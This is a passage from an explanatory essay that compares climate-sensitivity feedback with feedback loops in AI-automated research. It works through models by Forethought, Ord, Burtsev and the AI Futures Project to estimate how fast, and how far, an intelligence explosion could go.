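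Nobody knows how the consequences of AI grow with either scale, so neither scale is wrong. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, thinking 4 times as fast. Each would also be more able than the best human expert, by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. A fat tail in effective computing power might therefore mean a fat tail in the number of AI researchers but a much thinner tail in how able each one is.

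#### What stays the same in every measure

Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense. If one reaches infinity at a certain date, the other does too, so the point at which the feedback factor reaches one doesn't depend on which measure researchers use. But whether growth counts as faster than exponential does depend on the measure, because exponential growth in a quantity is linear growth in its logarithm.

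The loop strength also stays the same under some changes in how capability is measured. Cunningham and colleagues note that two of the elasticities in their condition depend on the scale used to measure capability, but their product does not. In their calibration, 1% better algorithms raise capability by 6.5%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by roughly 0.09%. If capability were instead defined as the exponential of one tenth of the index, the two elasticities would be 0.65 and 0.9, and their product would still be about 0.6.

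Forethought's estimates involve a similar conversion. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a system to a given ability halves about every six months. Better training also makes each AI researcher more able, and Forethought estimates that halving this requirement is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Measured in researchers, software therefore doubles about every three months. In this measure, the initial speed g0 is twice as high and λ − β is half as large, so their product and the feedback factor are unchanged. For a given period, the tail index of the software level depends only on g0, so it is half as large.

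#### A fat tail made by the measure

A measure can rise to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on a certain date, this average becomes infinite on that date, while the percentage of correct answers reaches 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way of measuring. An early description of black holes had one at the outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from their choice of coordinates.

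Ord's example leads back to the gain formula. Suppose a system completes each task correctly with probability q. It always attempts a first task, attempts a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on until its first mistake. The expected number of attempts is

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q)

A system that is right 95% of the time attempts 20 tasks on average, up to and including its first mistake, and one that is right 99% of the time attempts 100. If someone is unsure how reliable a future system will be and considers perfect reliability possible, this average can have a tail index of 1. This doesn't require feedback, since one task need not affect the next.

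This matters for the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress published by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes on half its attempts. Ord regards it as somewhat like the average time between mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might do far harder tasks with much less computing power. A sharply rising time horizon is therefore weak evidence of a feedback factor close to one.

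### Exact matches and looser ones

The table compares the climate formula with its two counterparts in AI research. In the middle column, r becomes s × r because automation is partial.

| | Climate | AI research, growing computing power | AI research, fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the loop amplifies | Eventual warming | Eventual growth rate of the AI workforce | Growth rate of software after T years |
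| Response without feedback | ΔT0 | gC | g0 |
| Feedback factor | f | r | (λ − β) × g0 × T |
| No feedback | f = 0 | r = 0 | r = 1 |
| Critical value | f = 1 | r = 1 | r = 1 + 1/(β × g0 × T) |

The climate formula is an exact match for models of AI progress when computing power grows and the weights stay constant. The returns parameter r is the share of a response that comes back as further input, separate loops add up, and errors grow with the square of the gain. Roe and Baker's reasoning about the tail applies without change when r is below one.

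With fixed computing power, the formula holds exactly, but the feedback factor measures how far a steadily strengthening process has gone, rather than a fixed share of something that returns on each pass. Any statement about its tail therefore needs a date. A claim that software has a 5% chance of growing faster than 30 per year must specify when, whereas a claim that climate sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding 8 °C is complete without a date.

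The match between tail indices is only an analogy, because a tail index depends on which quantity is measured. There are good reasons to measure warming in degrees, which gives an index of 1. The speed of software progress can also have an index of 1, but the same events can have an index of one third when researchers measure the level of software, and no power-law tail when they measure its logarithm.

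## What changes when the critical value can be crossed

Roe and Baker could leave a feedback factor of one or more out of their distribution because it had only a 0.4% chance and made no physical sense. The Earth's history supports that choice, since the planet has been much warmer than it is today, including in the Eocene, and its temperature settled each time. That record doesn't rule out a jump from one stable climate to another, but it makes endless warming very unlikely.

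AI research has no such record, because no laboratory has yet let AI do all of its research. Steady progress so far is not evidence that r is below one, because the acceleration would appear only once AI supplied most of the labour. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that r would then exceed one, based on how software has improved as the number of human researchers grew.

### A tail and a lump

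When computing power is growing, the simple model therefore gives a fat tail from the 42% of Forethought's distribution that lies below one, and no finite answer for the other 58%.

In the climate example, the lump is too small to affect the median or the 95th percentile much. For AI, the median falls inside the lump, so the simple model cannot give even a typical outcome.

The mean gain is finite if we assume that something stops the gain at a fixed maximum and that every runaway ends there. The table shows this mean, using Roe and Baker's worked example for the climate and Forethought's distribution for AI.

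| Maximum gain | Mean gain, climate | Mean gain, AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 590 |

For AI, the mean is only slightly more than 58% of the maximum. Loop strengths below one, including the whole fat tail, contribute less than 3 to the mean of 61. The size of an AI takeoff therefore depends mostly on what stops it, and the shape of the distribution near f = 1, which is debated for climate, would matter much less.

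### What could end the acceleration

Ord describes several ceilings on AI progress, at very different heights. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. A lower ceiling comes from the matter and energy within reach, since using the resources of other stars would take a very long time. The best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural networks far short of other algorithms. AI systems may also lack training data for some skills, especially those that rely on knowledge people find hard to put into words. Progress could stall below all these ceilings because of flaws in the AI that started the process.

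Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence. People who discuss such explosions sometimes assume that they would end only at those limits, and so picture the result as nearly omniscient. Two explosions could also stop at different levels.

He expects growth to pass through four phases. It begins as the ordinary exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI takes over, each trip round the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loop can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops climbing and growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth flattens as AI ability nears a ceiling.

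This also limits what a measurement of r can show. Ord argues that a value above one over some stretch of progress is evidence for an explosion, but that whether growth continues depends on the whole path, including parts nobody has reached yet. Growth can be slow in one stretch and faster in a later one, or the reverse.

In Burtsev's model, AI capability runs from 0 today to an effective limit of 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and AI far beyond it at 0.8. Rising difficulty ends the acceleration as capability nears the limit. He compares possible paths by varying only the gain in research productivity from more capable AI. The share of that gain that survives rises from one half towards one as capability grows. The times in the next table are his results, and the ranges in the second column follow from his formula.

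| Gain | Capability range where progress amplifies itself | Years to reach 0.5 | Years from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | None | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

All five paths approach the same limit of 1, but stronger feedback makes them approach it much faster. Raising the gain from 3 to 15 makes the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 about 26 times as fast. Feedback speeds up progress even when it never reaches the critical value. With a gain of 0.5, AI reaches 0.8 about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

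These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year starting point to match expert surveys, and says no direct evidence yet determines the gain or the rate at which research gets harder.

Physical infrastructure could stop a takeoff even sooner. In another of Burtsev's examples, AI at 0.8 needs 100 times as much computing power as AI at 0.5, while the available computing power grows by about 28% a year. With a gain of 3, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 takes 12 years, during which computing power grows about 19-fold. If the world starts with eight times the computing power that AI at 0.5 needs, supply stays ahead of demand. If it starts with only twice as much, supply runs short and the move takes longer. With a gain of 15, the software could improve from 0.5 to 0.8 in less than half a year, while computing power would grow by only 12%. To avoid a shortage, the world would have to start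 with about 90 times the computing power that AI at 0.5 needs. Strong feedback therefore makes it more likely that a hardware shortage ends the acceleration.

### How a bounded quantity can resemble a fat tail

Strictly speaking, any ceiling removes the fat tail, because no outcome can exceed it. But outcomes below the ceiling can still span a huge range, and their probabilities can fall as slowly as a power law. This happens because feedback turns modest uncertainty about the ceiling's height into large uncertainty about speed.

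In Forethought's simulation, for example, r falls by the same amount each time the software level doubles, and it reaches zero at the effective limits. Progress accelerates until r falls to 1. If r starts at 2, that happens after half the doublings needed to reach the limits. The table shows the fastest pace of software progress as a multiple of the pace just after AI takes over the research, with λ at the paper's median of 0.3. The distance to the limits is in years of AI progress at recent rates.

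| r at the start | Share of the distance covered while accelerating | Peak pace, limits 6 years away | Limits 11 years away | Limits 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 2.7 | 6 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 10 | 72 | 500 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 39 | 820 | 17,000 |

When r starts at 1.2, the distance to the limits hardly affects the peak pace, because progress begins to slow long before it reaches them. But every extra year of distance raises the peak pace by nearly half when r starts at 2.5. If the distance is then equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 16 years, the peak pace is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 500. The chance of exceeding 50 is 59%, falling to 41% for 100 and 24% for 200. Under a power law with a tail index of 1, each doubling would halve the chance. Here the chance falls more slowly over that range, but it reaches zero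 at 500.

The largest figures in the table are not believable, since training time for new systems would limit the pace long before it rose 17,000-fold. But a distribution that ends at 500 can cause the same practical difficulty as a fat tail, because its average depends heavily on the cutoff.

### Forethought's simulation

The simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company. It assumes that computing power stays constant from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check it for safety or to understand what the AI has done. Each run draws four inputs at random, then adds up the time each doubling of software takes.

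| Input | Lowest value | Median | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ, including the weight of thinking | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits is equally likely to take any value in its range. The other three inputs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

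Forethought estimated the immediate speed-up in several ways. Surveys of AI researchers gave 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. A simple economic model gave 15, with a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and a factor of 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought set its median estimate lower, at 8, because less capable AI systems would probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

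The simulation's results are given in years of ordinary AI progress packed into a shorter time. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. Since computing power is constant in the simulation, software must make six years of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress.

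The next table gives the results for the main version and two variants. In one variant, developers retrain their systems more and more quickly as progress speeds up. In the other, AI's contribution to research increases gradually over five years, and r starts higher and the limits start further away.

| Version | 3 years of progress in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
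|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The chance of three years of progress in one year is nearly the same in every version, while the chance of ten years in one year almost doubles in the last row. Forethought warns that the numbers are reliable to at most one significant figure. It concludes broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as at present and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how people build AI. The last part follows directly from the inputs, because no run can contain 30 years of progress if the limits are never more than 16 years away.

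To find which input drives the spread, one can run the model's equations with all four inputs at their medians, then change one at a time. At the medians, the fastest year contains about 4 years of progress.

| Input changed | Years of progress in the fastest year, at its lowest value | At its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up | 1 | 7 |
| r at the start | 1 | 11 |
| Distance to effective limits | 3 | 5 |
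| λ | 4 | 4 |

The returns parameter r has the largest effect, followed by the immediate speed-up. When r is 3.6, software makes 10 years of progress in under three months and then nearly exhausts the 11 years available. The distance to the limits has a small effect when r is 1.2, because progress begins to slow after less than two years' worth of advances, but it has a much larger effect when r is high, as the table of peak speeds showed. The ranking of the inputs therefore depends on their values. The most extreme outcomes require both a high r and a large distance to the limits.

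### How far away are the limits?

Forethought calls the distance to effective limits a massive remaining uncertainty. It estimates that training an AI system that can replace human researchers might take 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴, so matching human learning would make training about 10,000 times as efficient. Forethought uses a range of 100 to a million times to allow for errors in both figures.

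The other part is how far learning could improve beyond the human brain. Forethought lists possible gains, mostly by informed guesswork.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data than a person can take in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
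| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these come to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Forethought lowered the top figure to 10¹⁰ because 10¹⁴ seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice. Including the improvement needed to match human learning brings the range to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶. At the recent rate of about a tenfold increase in effective computing power a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

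Readers of the paper have objected that this range is too narrow. Nothing in the argument explains why better learning algorithms should give a gain of at most 30 and not 300 or 3 million, and the known physical limits on computing hardly constrain the gain. Tom Davidson, who built the model with Tom Houlden, largely agreed. He accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would raise the probability of dramatic explosions. He still thought the estimate was somewhat informative, because ten years of progress would require a larger improvement in efficiency than researchers have ever measured in machine learning.

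Another objection was that large improvements do happen, since the cost of transistors fell by a factor of about 10⁸ between 1969 and 2005. In response, Davidson raised the highest possible gain over human learning from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ and reran the model. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to about 25%, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

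The distance to the limits explains this pattern. Even the nearest limits in the original range are six years away, so they seldom prevent three years of progress. But in 40% of the original runs the limits are less than ten years away, which makes ten years of progress impossible whatever the other inputs are. The disputed estimate therefore matters little for a moderately fast takeoff but a great deal for an extreme one.

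Some researchers think the limits are much closer. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, even a very high r would produce only a short burst.

### Simulated takeoff times

Unlike Forethought's main simulation, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets computing power grow. It measures takeoff by the time from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to a superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, by twice as much as the best humans outperform a median professional.

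Its main feedback runs through "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the one before, even without more computing power or better coding. The fastest simulated takeoffs usually depend on this. Other runs take months or years, and in some the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives.

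With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three years. The other 57% of runs take longer or never reach superintelligence. We would expect a spread this wide if some runs were above the critical value and others were below it.

Lifland's own forecasts are 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure by 17 points mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware production and the wider economy. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model's estimate of takeoff speed less than its estimate of when takeoff begins.

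In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. By November, METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. On that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

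The estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. A doubling of speed could bring full automation sooner, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. The takeoff probabilities of 26% and 43% predate METR's estimate.

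### Feedback or wide ranges?

Even without feedback, a wide range of inputs can produce a wide range of outcomes. Suppose that in Forethought's simulation the pace of software progress stayed constant after the initial speed-up. Since software accounts for half of overall progress, a speed-up of 6 is enough to produce three years of progress in one, and a speed-up of 20 is enough to produce ten. The table compares the results with those of the full simulation.

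| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the constant pace gives nearly the same chances as the full simulation. This is partly a coincidence, because feedback speeds up some runs while falling returns and nearby limits slow others. Still, Forethought's one-year chances are close to what its guess about the initial speed-up would give by itself, so they are weak evidence about the strength of the feedback loop.

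The four-month results do depend on feedback, which roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress and accounts for every case of ten years. Even a constant 32-fold speed-up would give only about five years of progress in four months, so any run that reaches ten must have r above one and limits at least ten years of progress away.

The climate differs here, because almost all of the spread in Roe and Baker's example comes from feedback.

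Combining several wide ranges does not create a fat tail either. When independent uncertain factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the product tends towards a log-normal distribution, not a power law. Every input in the simulation also has a maximum, and these maximums determine where the tail ends. Forethought chose the 32-fold maximum for the initial speed-up and the 16-year maximum for the limits by judgement, so the far end of the simulated tail is weak evidence of how fast a real takeoff could be.

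## How long extreme outcomes take to arrive

The loudspeaker needed more passes to reach full loudness when its feedback was stronger. The highest climate sensitivities also take the longest to show. AI research behaves similarly when its feedback is below the critical value, but above that value, the strongest feedback produces extreme speed soonest.

### Response time in a simple climate

Treat the Earth's surface as a layer of water that stores heat. Let H be the heat that each square metre must absorb to warm by 1 °C, and let W be the warming so far. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds energy ΔR, and the warmer surface sends (1 − f) × W/λ0 back to space, where λ0 is the warming per watt without feedback. The difference warms the water:

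H × dW/dt = ΔR − (1 − f) × W/λ0

Warming stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives the familiar λ0ΔR/(1 − f). Until then, the gap between current and final temperature shrinks exponentially, with a response time of

H × λ0/(1 − f)

The climate's response time is the time the surface takes to complete about 63% of its warming. Feedback multiplies this time by 1/(1 − f), the same factor by which it multiplies the warming. A planet with strong feedback sheds little extra heat for each degree it warms, so it must warm more, and for longer, to regain its energy balance.

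For a layer 75 metres deep, H is about 10 watt-years per square metre per degree, so the response time without feedback is 3 years. The table shows the warming if carbon dioxide doubles overnight.

| f | Response time | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 years | 0.36 °C | 1.7 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 0.65 | 9 years | 0.38 °C | 2.4 °C | 3.4 °C | 3.4 °C |
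| 0.85 | 20 years | 0.39 °C | 3.1 °C | 7.9 °C | 8.0 °C |
| 0.95 | 60 years | 0.40 °C | 3.7 °C | 19 °C | 24 °C |

In the first year, f makes almost no difference, because feedback responds to warming and there has been hardly any yet. Warming therefore starts at ΔR/H, or 0.4 °C a year, in every row.

### The deep ocean

The response times in the table are too short, because the real ocean is thousands of metres deep and keeps absorbing heat long after its surface layer has warmed. *Climate sensitivity* (Roe and Bauman, 2012) cites a 1985 result by James Hansen and colleagues that the response time grows with the square of climate sensitivity. Heat diffusing downwards reaches a depth proportional to the square root of the time elapsed, so H also grows as the square root of time. If the response time is proportional to H times the gain, and H is proportional to the square root of the response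 time, then the response time is proportional to the gain squared. If a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C takes 50 years to complete 63% of its warming, one with a sensitivity of 15 °C takes 5,000 years.

In a 2009 paper subtitled *Why Is Climate Change So Predictable?*, Roe and Baker describe the ocean's uptake of heat as a temporary negative feedback. Suppose the deep ocean takes 1 watt per square metre from the surface for each degree of surface warming. With λ0 at 0.3, this lowers the feedback factor f by 0.3. An f of 0.65 then acts like 0.35 and gives 1.8 °C of warming instead of 3.4 °C, and an f of 0.85 gives 2.7 °C instead of 8 °C. By the G² rule, a spread of 0.13 around an f of 0.65 makes the warming uncertain by 0.37 °C instead of 1.3 °C. The uncertainty grows again as the deep ocean warms and takes up less heat.

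Roe and Bauman simulated this using a model with a surface layer and a deep ocean, in which heat diffuses downwards and cold water wells up. They used the distribution of f from Roe and Baker's worked example and ignored values more than three standard deviations from the mean. The highest remaining value is 1.04, which is above the critical value and would in theory lead to endless warming. After an instant doubling of carbon dioxide, even a planet with that value takes about 250 years to warm by 6 °C. The median planet warms by less than 3 °C in the first thousand years, although it would eventually warm by 3.4 °C.

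The range of possible temperatures stays narrow for the first few centuries, then widens upwards. Roe and Bauman measure this asymmetry with skewness, which is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one. It is 0.79 after 50 years, 1.03 after 100, 1.29 after 200 and still only 1.91 after 1,000. It becomes infinite only as time goes to infinity.

They conclude that, strictly speaking, there is no fat tail at any finite date, because the planet cannot be hotter than the energy it has accumulated allows. The one-layer equation supports this even if f can take any value. Warming rises linearly with time when f is one, and exponentially, at a rate proportional to f − 1, when f is above one. If f is normally distributed, the temperature on a given date has an upper tail like that of a log-normal distribution, which is thinner than any power law.

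Roe and Bauman point out that enough carbon dioxide would guarantee high temperatures on timescales that matter to society. Their finding that extreme warming arrives slowly concerns only the risk that comes from high climate sensitivity.

The timing of extreme warming matters for Weitzman's argument that extremes could dominate the economics of climate policy. Roe and Bauman used one of his illustrative damage functions, in which 6 °C of warming halves consumption and 12 °C removes 99% of it. They found that people today should give up less than 1% of consumption to avoid even the most extreme path. The calculation assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year and that losses matter less to richer people. Together, these assumptions discount future losses at 6% a year, so a loss 250 years away counts for about a three-millionth of the same loss today. Roe and Bauman call these practices common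 but controversial, and their result depends on them as much as on how slowly the ocean warms. With slower economic growth, distant losses would count for much more.

### Waiting for a blow-up on fixed computing power

When AI does all the research on fixed computing power, 1/g falls by λ − β each year, where g is the growth rate of software. If r is above one, 1/g reaches zero after

1/((λ − β) × g0)

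years, and the simple model then gives infinite speed. The table shows this blow-up time for an initial speed g0 of 3 a year, close to the recent pace, and for 22 a year, which includes Forethought's median eightfold speed-up from full automation.

| λ − β | r, if β is 0.25 | Blow-up time, initial speed 3 | Blow-up time, initial speed 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 33 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 6.7 years | 11 months |
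| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 years | 2.7 months |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 years | 1.8 months |

The blow-up time has a fat tail with index 1. It exceeds t years when λ − β lies between zero and 1/(g0 × t), so doubling t halves the chance, as long as values of λ − β just above zero are possible. With λ at 0.3, an initial speed of 3 and Forethought's distribution of r, the median blow-up time is 2.3 years among the cases where r exceeds one. The chance that it exceeds 5 years is 20%, compared with 9% for 10 years and 4.5% for 20. These figures ignore any ceiling on software. Uncertainty near the critical value creates a long tail of slow explosions, while fast ones need r well above one or a large initial speed-up.

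Software can improve quickly even when the blow-up is distant. When λ − β is 0.05 and the initial speed is 3, the speed takes 3.3 years to double, but the software level rises about a million-fold in that time. Even without acceleration, it would rise 22,000-fold. The early years of slow global warming, by contrast, are mild.

### Climbing towards a steady speed

If computing power keeps growing at a rate gC and r is below one, the software growth rate g settles at r × gC/(1 − r). Getting close to that rate can take years, because extra chips increase g by a proportion of at most λ × gC a year, and falling returns reduce this increase. With λ at 0.3 and computing power growing 3.3-fold a year (a gC of about 1.2), the limit is 0.36 a year, so g takes at least 1.9 years to double.

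The next table starts each case at a speed of 3.

| r | Speed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 11 | 19 | 23 |
| 1.05 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 46 | – | Infinite after 6.2 years |

The last two rows differ by only 10% after a year but end far apart. Going from 3 to half the eventual speed takes about 5 years at r = 0.95 and 10 years at r = 0.99, although the eventual speed is five times as high at r = 0.99. The delay therefore grows much more slowly than the gain, whereas in the climate it grows at least as fast as the gain.

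High eventual speeds may also never arrive, because the amount of hardware has to keep growing while the speed climbs. Ten years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's AI computing power by about 150,000.

### The time to go round the loop

The equations so far assume that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. But AI developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether AI ability can reach infinity at a finite date.

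Suppose the rate of improvement equals the square of the current ability, A². In the continuous model, ability starting at 2 reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If improvements instead arrive in steps that each add A² to A, ability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It is still finite after any finite number of steps, so if each step takes a fixed time, it is finite on every date.

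To reach infinity on some date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before then. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

The second condition, that the gains add up without limit, is easy to meet. Adding the same small amount in each loop is enough, and even shrinking amounts can be. It is much harder to meet the first condition, that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period. If one loop takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit, although more than 12,000 loops finish within the first ten years.

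Ord illustrates a loop that meets both conditions with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AIs do research that doubles the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes 2 years, but the AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes 1 year and the one after that 6 months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years.

If each loop takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took, the total time is the first loop's time multiplied by 1/(1 − q). This is the gain formula applied to time. If the first loop takes six months and each later loop takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is five years, or fifty years if each takes 1% less.

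Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Finding better training methods takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else improves. In the 10% example, if a loop could not take less than one month, generation times would stop shortening after about 50 months.

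Growth can therefore keep speeding up forever without becoming infinite on any date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. He does not find this reassuring, since even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

### Slow amplification near the threshold

Burtsev includes the delay directly. He follows a small extra improvement and asks how quickly the lead that it gives grows. Let h be the current speed of progress multiplied by the rate at which research gets harder, R the reproduction number and τ the delay in years before an improvement returns as better research. Close to the threshold, the lead grows at a yearly rate of about

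h × (R − 1)/(1 + h × R × τ)

In the Jones equation with full automation and no losses, h is β × g and R is r. With no delay, the formula reduces to (λ − β) × g, which is one divided by the blow-up time.

With β = 0.25, r = 1.2 and the half-year delay Burtsev uses in his main scenarios, the lead doubles every 6.7 years at a speed of 3, compared with 4.6 years without the delay. At a speed of 22, it doubles every 2.7 years, compared with 7.6 months without the delay. The delay makes doubling take about 1.5 times as long for the slow loop and more than four times as long for the fast one. Any model without a delay will therefore exaggerate the benefit of a large initial speed-up, unless the delay shrinks as well.

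The lead cannot grow faster than ln R/τ, however fast research becomes, because it can grow only R-fold on each pass through the feedback loop. With R = 1.2 and a delay τ of half a year, the lead takes at least 1.9 years, or almost four passes, to double.

Economy-wide loops start more slowly still. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that in a simple model, growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector. They add that when feedback is close to the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge. Under the blow-up formula, a world economy growing by 3% a year (g0 = 0.03) would take 67 years to blow up even if the exponent on output exceeded one by 0.5.

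In Davidson and colleagues' fastest illustration, the model could reach a singularity within six years if AI did all software research and a small fraction of the work in the rest of the economy. This calculation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, which they consider important to the economics of AI. They think rapid automation of new tasks could offset these bottlenecks, so the six years are better read as a possibility than as a forecast.

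### The weak signal in early trends

The strength of the feedback is hard to infer from early trends. In the one-layer climate model, the first year's warming is 0.38 °C when the feedback factor f is 0.65 and 0.40 °C when f is 0.95, though the eventual warming is 3.4 °C and 24 °C respectively. A 5% error in the added energy would hide the first-year difference, and the real uncertainty in that energy is far larger.

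The next table shows the equivalent for AI research on fixed computing power, with λ = 0.3 and an initial speed of 3. Software levels are multiples of the starting level.

| r | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 10 | 52 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 20 | 400 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 26 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 54 | 4.6 million |

After three months, the fading case and the strongly accelerating one differ by about 10%. A 6% error in the initial speed would be enough to make an r of 1 look like an r of 2. Noisy measures of AI ability or a modest change in computing power could easily hide a difference of that size. The difference becomes obvious over time because small differences in speed compound.

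The consequences of waiting differ between the two fields. In Roe and Bauman's simulation, the possible climates take centuries to separate, but the hottest also take centuries to become extreme, so people could cut emissions in the meantime. In AI takeoff, an r of 2 makes the software level after a year nearly three times what it would be with an r of 1, and the simple model reaches infinite speed about 15 months later.

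## How well each critical parameter is known

Researchers can learn little about f or r from early trends, so they have to estimate both in other ways. Climate scientists have several kinds of evidence about f, drawn from different physics and different periods of the Earth's history. Nearly all estimates of r come from comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew.

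### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* that doubling carbon dioxide would most probably warm the planet by about 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. The panel relied mainly on a few runs of climate models from two research groups. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and moved it back to 1.5 °C in 2013, when it gave no best estimate because different kinds of evidence disagreed.

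Roe and Baker had forecast that the next IPCC range would look much like the last, and in 2013 it did. Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues (2020) narrowed the range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They found a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, and a 90% chance that it lies between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. (They assess a slightly different quantity, extrapolated from the first 150 years of the climate's response.) The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The table converts the likely ranges into f, with 1.2 °C as the warming without feedback.

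| Assessment | Likely range | Feedback factor f |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 0.20 to 0.73 |
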